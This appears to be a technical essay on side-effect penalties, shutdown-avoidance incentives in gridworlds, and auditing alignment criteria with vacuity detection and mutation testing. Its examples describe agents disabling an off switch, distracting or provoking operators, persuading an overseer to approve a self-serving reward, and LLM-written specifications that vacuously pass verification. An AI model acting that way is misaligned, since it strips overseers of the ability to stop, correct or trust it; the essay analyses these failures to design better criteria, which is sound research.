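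The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. An agent with this baseline earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back, so that it broke as it would have anyway. An agent with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, neither took the dish nor put the vase back.

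Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline along with attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty that TurnTrout considered for shutdown. Instead of counting reachable states, AUP uses a set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent's reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

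where Qᵢ is the most discounted reward the agent could get under auxiliary function i after that action. Gains in ability count as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would let the agent avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds where the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, rescue a vase and put it back, or block a pallet on its way to a person. They used 30 random auxiliary functions, though five were enough in the crate gridworld. A tick means the agent achieved the best outcome.

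| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP without looking ahead | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| no penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

The second row fails because the agent has two steps to disable the switch. Suppose an auxiliary function gives 1 for every step the agent is on, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250, and doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty is tiny. The full version makes the comparison after the agent does nothing for several more steps, by which time it is still on if it disabled the switch and off if it didn't.

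Relative reachability fails twice in this comparison because it uses the never-acted baseline and penalises only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass with their design choices, so the table supports those choices more than it supports using auxiliary rewards instead of reachable states.

### When the state records too much

The states in these gridworlds describe little more than the positions of a few objects, and Turner and colleagues hide the time step from the agent. Both choices matter. Suppose an agent acts twice, and each time it can wait, move between two spots, or break a vase. The table gives the relative reachability penalty for its first action, compared with waiting.

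| The state contains | Penalty for moving | Penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| position and vase | 0 | 0.50 |
| position, vase and clock | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| full record of actions | 0.31 | 0.31 |

A clock makes a harmless move look partly irreversible, because the agent can no longer reach certain places at certain times. This matters less in longer episodes. With ten steps, the penalty is 0.05 for the harmless move and 0.43 for breaking the vase, so the agent still has much more reason to avoid breaking it.

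If the state includes a full record of the agent's history, an agent that has done anything except wait can never reach a history that begins with waiting. Moving and breaking the vase therefore make the same histories unreachable. The penalty then depends only on whether the agent acted, so a penalty large enough to protect the vase also stops the agent from moving.

A clock in the state description is enough to make the simpler measure useless when the baseline is the starting state. Nothing can return the world to step 0, so every action, including waiting, gets the maximum penalty of 1. This happened in the sushi restaurant, where the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty did not affect its behaviour.

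AUP has the same weakness if its auxiliary functions assign random rewards to complete histories. Moving and breaking the vase leave the agent with equally many histories to choose from, as long as neither action ends the episode, so on average both change its attainable reward by the same amount.

A full record also removes the distinction between comparing visited states and comparing actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to compare visited states because small differences in action can lead to very different states, such as dangerous glucose levels. But they prove that if the state contains every word a language model has written so far, the KL penalty on visited states equals the KL penalty on actions.

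For large state spaces, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a coarser version of reachability. The designer chooses a distance δ between states, and an agent that can get within δ of a target receives partial credit of e^(−δ). If different states are infinitely far apart, this reduces to exact reachability. If δ ignores the clock and the record, the result in the first row of the table applies again. Turner and colleagues suggest learning auxiliary functions from earlier tasks, such as handling vases or cleaning, so that the agent avoids changes that affect those tasks.

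Either way, somebody decides which differences matter. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, imagines a robot whose fastest route runs through a shallow pool, with a bucket of slightly saltier water in the way. Kicking the bucket into the pool is easy to reverse if people care only about the amount of water, hard if they need that exact balance of salts for an industrial process, and impossible if the water comes from a dead husband's last bath. Turner replied that an AUP agent would just walk around the bucket. That works here, but Armstrong points out that an agent can't do anything at all if it avoids every change that some utility function would count as a disaster.

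### Requiring useful work

Doing nothing has a penalty of zero under the stepwise baseline, so an idle agent meets any limit on side effects. It also meets requirements such as "never deceive the operator" and "never touch the off switch". *Conservative Agency* shows how easily a designer can end up with such an agent. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals λ and the total reward for finishing is 1 − λ. This total is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67, but if λ is above 1, the total is negative and the agent never finishes.

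*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ while the agent runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is better than guessing λ, but an idle agent can also meet such a guarantee unless failing to do the job counts as an undesirable outcome.

Idleness isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. If the designer uses inaction as the baseline for penalties, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would have spilled it anyway. But if an idle agent does meet a safety criterion, that criterion needs to be paired with a minimum level of useful work.

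A criterion can combine safety and usefulness in a single score. Turner and colleagues, for example, give an agent 1 for completing the task and −2 for causing the side effect. An idle agent gets 0 and a careful one gets 1. However, an agent that always finishes but causes the side effect 40% of the time averages 0.2, which still beats the idle agent. If that is unacceptable, the criterion should set two separate limits, for example that the agent completes at least 90% of tasks and causes the side effect in at most 1%.

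A minimum usefulness requirement can also be vacuous. "The agent is useful for some task" excludes no agent, because even an idle agent is perfectly useful according to its own lookup reward. The author has to specify the task first. "At least as good as the base policy" excludes no agent if the base policy is the worst one available, and very few if it is nearly the worst. A required completion rate of zero also excludes no agent.

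Setting the minimum completion rate too high can exclude the safe agents. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is an unfinished job. An idle agent gets a perfect score there, and requiring every agent to finish would exclude those that accept shutdown. In the four-action example, Leave finishes the job half the time. A required completion rate of 60% rules out Leave and Press but admits Distract and Disable.

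A better minimum for that example counts only the episodes in which nobody presses the button. An agent that chooses Leave finishes the job in all of them. An agent that chooses Press produces no such episodes, so the author must state that it fails. An agent that chooses Provoke still passes, although it finishes only one job in ten overall because it gets the operator to stop it the rest of the time. The author therefore also needs the requirement by Soares and colleagues that the agent has no incentive to cause the button to be pressed.

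## Auditing a criterion from start to finish

A new requirement can make an old one pointless, so an author has to recheck the whole criterion after every change. Engineers who verify hardware and software have had a routine for part of this recheck since the 1990s. They use model checkers, programs that search every possible run of a system for one that breaks a specification, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". If a design never issues a request, the model checker finds no violation and reports success, even if the circuit that should answer is missing.

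### Vacuity detection

In 1997, Beer and colleagues described an efficient test for this problem that works on a restricted set of specifications. Kupferman and Vardi extended it to more expressive ones in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. Applied to the specification about requests, the test has three steps:

1. Check the original specification. Suppose it passes.
2. Replace "gets an answer" with something that is always false. The new specification holds only if no request ever occurs.
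3. Check the new specification. If it passes too, the part about answers made no difference, and the original passed vacuously. If it fails, the model checker returns a run that contains a request.

A run from the last step is called an interesting witness. It satisfies the original specification, so it shows the system receiving a request and answering it.

One replacement is enough here because extra answers can never turn a pass into a failure. If the specification passes with "false" in that position, it passes with anything there. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) proves that for such specifications we only need to compare the verdicts for "true" and "false", which is about as hard as the original check. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) recommend making this comparison with every model-checking run.

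To test the earlier specification, "if somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down", we replace "the agent shuts down" with "false". This gives "nobody ever presses the button", which is true of Disable but false of Leave. The witness for Leave is an episode in which the operator presses the button and the agent stops. The new specification is also false of Distract, because the operator still presses the button in one episode out of 20, so vacuity detection flags Disable but not Distract.

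Model checkers test one system at a time, whereas a criterion is vacuous if every system passes. We can still use the method by replacing part of the criterion and checking whether the set of policies that pass changes.

### Mutation testing

Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. Replacing a phrase with "false" is only one way to strengthen a property. Mutation testing tries many small changes, and software testers use it to judge their tests by putting deliberate errors into a program and counting how many the tests catch. We can judge a specification the same way, or change the specification itself and see whether any verdict changes.

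*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives an example of a weak specification. A language model asked for a condition that a correct program should satisfy may write that the length of a list is at least 0, which is true of correct and faulty programs alike. "The log is blank" is a stronger condition in the off-switch example. If we treat the other three actions as faulty versions of Leave, it rules out Disable and Press but not Distract.

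Testing can also catch specifications that are too strong. Mittelman, Goldstein and Lampropoulos (2026), in *Testing Theorems, Fully Automatically*, generate random cases to find mistakes in a theorem's statement before anyone spends hours trying to prove a false theorem.

### Empty specifications in machine-written proofs

Language models can now write a program, its specification and a proof that the two match. A proof checker can confirm the proof, but it can't confirm that the specification requires anything of the program. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often the specification requires nothing. They reproduced a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of coding problems. In Dafny, a postcondition states what a program's result must satisfy.

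| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepted the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition uses a separately defined specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had proved things like termination but not that the answers were right. The likely reason is the example in the prompt, which had no postcondition and put its test cases in statements that Dafny assumes instead of proving. Vempaty and colleagues say their experiment can't separate this from other causes.

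The middle row is better evidence of emptiness than the last row, because a program can have a good postcondition that doesn't refer to a separate specification, and a separate specification can be useless. In one of their examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any non-negative number, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

They also built a system that rejects any proof without such a reference. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests, though some of these failures may come from translating Dafny into Rust. Correct code also often came with a faulty specification. On the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also passed further checks of the specification, which included running the postcondition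 on right and wrong outputs.

Other studies have found similar problems. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that when successful outputs in three verification languages were inspected manually, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile but expressed only 60.5% of them faithfully.

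They also describe a tool that had to formalise a deliberately wrong step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct number is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became provable, just as "every request gets an answer" is true when there are no requests. Replacing 51 with any other number would expose the problem, because the result would still be provable.

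A different failure occurs when the specification is derived from the program it is supposed to test. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that models wrote for incorrect programs. When a specification wrongly let the program pass, the usual reason was that the faulty code had misled the model, not that the specification was merely weak. This explained 82% of such cases for GPT-5.5. A specification copied from a program is a lookup reward for that program, which passes whatever it does because it is being compared with its own behavior.

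The largest recent project avoided this because the model didn't choose what to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The properties came from existing fuzz tests, which try to crash a program by feeding it many generated inputs. As EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude had to prove that each test program would exit normally on every input under 64 MB, in a model of a particular computer. The core of the proof assistant Rocq then checked the proofs. Anthropic also published specifications that Claude couldn't prove and invited outsiders to verify the work. In an earlier project, described in Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, software generated each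 specification from the source code and graded a model's translation against it.

Claude found and patched bugs, so the properties did exclude some real programs. But a program that ignores its input and exits immediately also satisfies them. This doesn't matter for a library whose code stayed the same, but a patched library needs another test to check that it still works as intended.

### Writing out a criterion

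Suppose an author proposes that a system is aligned if its behaviour is optimal for some reward function its overseer approves. This sounds demanding, because an overseer would presumably reject bad reward functions. We can audit the criterion by adding two actions, Provoke and Idle, to the off-switch example. Provoke, as before, annoys the operator into pressing the button with probability 0.9. Idle leaves the button alone but does no work, so it ends in Off half the time and in a new state, Undone, the other half. Both leave the log blank. The author wants the criterion to admit Leave and exclude the other five actions.

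Written out, the criterion is:

**Version 1.** There is a reward function R such that the overseer approves R and the policy is optimal for R.

Whether a policy is optimal depends on the environment, which this version doesn't mention. The author could mean that for every environment there is a suitable R, or that one R suits every environment.

Suppose the overseer approves any reward R equal to the job's value plus a bonus for not interfering with the button, and the job is worth 10 in one environment and 20 in another. Like the earlier bonus for choosing Leave, this bonus stops the agent from interfering only if it is more than half the job's value. If R may vary with the environment, an agent can pass by jamming the button for the small job and leaving it alone for the large one. No single bonus produces this behaviour, because a bonus big enough for the large job is also big enough for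 the small one. The author should therefore require the same R in every environment.

Changing "some reward function" to "every reward function" would introduce a new problem. If the overseer approved nothing, every policy would pass.

Version 1 also admits every policy if the overseer approves a constant reward, so we add the usual requirement of unique optimality.

**Version 2.** There is a reward function R such that the overseer approves R and, in every environment, the policy is uniquely optimal for R.

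### Choosing the features

Nobody has defined "approves" yet, so we can replace "the overseer approves R" with "true" and see what the rest of the criterion excludes. The corner test gives these results for the ordinary environment:

| R may depend on | Actions that can be uniquely optimal |
|---|---|
| the action | all six |
| end state and log | Distract, Disable, Press, Provoke, Idle |
| end state | Disable, Press, Idle |
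| end state and whether the agent interfered | Leave, Disable, Press, Idle |

If R may depend on the action, every policy has a lookup reward, so the criterion relies entirely on the overseer. An overseer would probably reject the reward "1 for Disable, otherwise 0". But a lookup reward for a language model is as complicated as the model, so no overseer could read it, and approving it would amount to approving the model.

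When the features are the end state and the log, the criterion excludes only the action that the author wants. The last feature set is the only restricted one that admits Leave, but using it requires a definition of interference. As a first attempt, we can say that an agent interferes if it makes a press more or less likely than it would be if the agent did nothing.

**Version 3.** As version 2, but R may depend only on the end state and on whether the agent interfered with the button.

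### Defining approval

Several words in the criterion still need definitions:

| Word | What the author has left open | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|
| system | whether it includes tools, sub-agents and copies | the author |
| behaviour | what the system did in tests, or what it would do in any situation | the author |
| optimal | how close to the best is close enough, and in which environments | the author and the evaluator |
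| overseer | who it is, and what happens if several overseers disagree | whoever deploys the system |
| approves | what the overseer examines, when, and by what standard | the overseer, before testing |
| interfered | the baseline, and which kinds of influence are acceptable | the author and the operators |

The meaning of "approves" matters most. If the overseer judges R by watching the system, R is irrelevant, and the criterion only requires the overseer to like the behaviour. If the overseer can approve R after the system has run, a persuasive system can pass by convincing the overseer to approve its lookup reward.

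The overseer should therefore state conditions for approval before anyone tests the system. The drawback is that people can't use what they learn later unless they write a new version and test again.

The do-nothing agent shows why the conditions have to cover work as well as safety. An overseer who worries only about safety might approve a reward of −1 for interference and 0 otherwise, under which Idle is as good as Leave. Suppose the overseer instead sets two conditions. For the same amount of interference, Done must have a higher reward than Off or Undone. For the same end state, not interfering must have a higher reward than interfering.

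**Version 4.** As version 3, but the overseer approves exactly the reward functions that meet these two conditions.

Idle now fails because Leave has the same chance of a press and finishes the job if no press comes. Press fails because Disable always does better. Only Leave and Disable can still be uniquely optimal. Disable passes if the bonus for not interfering is small compared with the value of the job.

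### Changing the environment

Suppose the overseer approves a reward equal to the job's value plus 6 for not interfering. This bonus is big enough to deter interference on a job worth 10 but not on one worth 20. A policy that leaves the button alone for small jobs and jams it for large ones therefore passes version 4.

To exclude that policy, the overseer can approve only rewards that rank every outcome without interference above every outcome with it. If no job is worth more than 100, a bonus of 101 for not interfering is enough. The drawback is that the agent will give up any job, however valuable, to avoid interfering, and somebody has to enforce the limit of 100.

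Now suppose the operator is away for the day. Nobody will press the button, so jamming it doesn't change the chance of a press and doesn't count as interference. Leave and Disable tie, so no action is uniquely optimal and every policy fails. Dropping the uniqueness requirement would let Leave pass, but Disable would pass too.

We can repair this by dropping uniqueness and defining interference more carefully. Uniqueness is no longer necessary, because the overseer's conditions already exclude constant rewards. An agent now interferes if it does any of the following:

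- presses the button itself;
- makes an attempted press less likely to work;
- changes the chance that the operator attempts a press by more than 5 percentage points, compared with doing nothing.

The last clause allows some influence because almost any useful work affects the operator a little. If it allowed none, an agent whose steady progress made the operator slightly less likely to press the button would count as interfering. But the clause also lets an agent pass if it deliberately lowers the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.46.

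**Version 5.** Under the new definition of interference, there is a reward function R that meets the stricter conditions and for which the policy is optimal in every environment.

### Allowing for imperfect systems

Trained systems are rarely exactly optimal, so nearly all of them would fail version 5. Suppose we instead accept any policy whose expected reward is within 5% of the best. With a job worth 10 and a bonus of 101, Leave is worth 106 and Idle 101. Idle passes because the bonus that protects the button is so large that finishing the job hardly affects the score.

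Separate limits on interference and unfinished work solve this.

**Version 6.** In every environment on a list fixed in advance, the system interferes in at most one episode in 1,000 and finishes at least 90% of jobs in the episodes where nobody presses the button. If there are no such episodes, the system fails.

This version doesn't mention a reward function or the overseer's approval. People now express their judgement about what matters by choosing the list of environments, the two limits and the definition of interference.

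A reward function would also specify what the agent should do in environments that aren't on the list, but an evaluator couldn't have confirmed that the system was following the approved one. Behaviour in a finite number of environments fits many reward functions that disagree elsewhere.

The checks, with what each one cost in this example, were:

| Check | Sign of failure | Repair | Cost of the repair |
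|---|---|---|---|
| write out the quantifiers | an agent passes by using a different reward in each environment | choose one reward for all of them | the author has to find one that suits them all |
| try a constant reward | every policy is optimal | require unique optimality | it excludes randomising agents and harmless ties |
| try the lookup reward | every policy passes | restrict the features | somebody has to define the features |
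| ask who defines each word | two readers reach different verdicts | state the conditions before testing | later judgements require a new version |
| try the do-nothing agent | it passes | require finished work | somebody has to choose the job and the minimum |
| change the environment but not the reward | bad behaviour passes, or every policy fails | put non-interference first and redefine it | the agent gives up valuable jobs |
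| allow small errors | an agent passes by neglecting one requirement | set separate limits | the guarantee covers only the listed environments |

### What the final version excludes

Suppose a list has three environments: the ordinary one, one with a job worth 20, and one with the operator away. An agent that knows which environment it is in has 6³ = 216 deterministic policies, and three of them pass. All three choose Leave while the operator is present. They differ only when the operator is away, when one chooses Leave, one Distract and one Provoke. These actions then have the same effect because there is nobody to influence.

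Mutation testing can now tell us whether each part of version 6 is necessary. We delete one part at a time and count again:

| Part deleted | Policies that pass, out of 216 |
|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| the requirement to finish jobs | 16 |
| the clause about whether an attempted press works | 16 |
| the clause about the chance of an attempt | 27 |
| the clause about the agent pressing the button itself | 3 |

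The last deletion doesn't change which test policies pass. While the operator is present, an agent that presses its own button leaves the operator no reason to try to press it, so the agent violates the clause about attempts. While the operator is away, such an agent leaves no episodes without a press, so it fails the work requirement. The deleted clause looks redundant only because our set of test policies is too small. Suppose an agent presses its own button in 4% of episodes while the operator is away and finishes the job in the rest. Only the deleted clause excludes this agent, so the author should keep the clause and add the agent to the tests.

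Suppose that in another environment the operator can watch the agent work, and seeing good progress lowers the chance that they attempt a press from 0.5 to 0.4. Leave now counts as interference because the drop exceeds the allowance of 5 percentage points, and Idle still fails because it does no work. If every other action also interferes or leaves the job unfinished, no policy passes. Raising the allowance to 10 points would admit Leave, but it would also admit an agent that deliberately distracts the operator to produce the same drop. To separate the two, the author has to say how informing an operator differs from distracting one.
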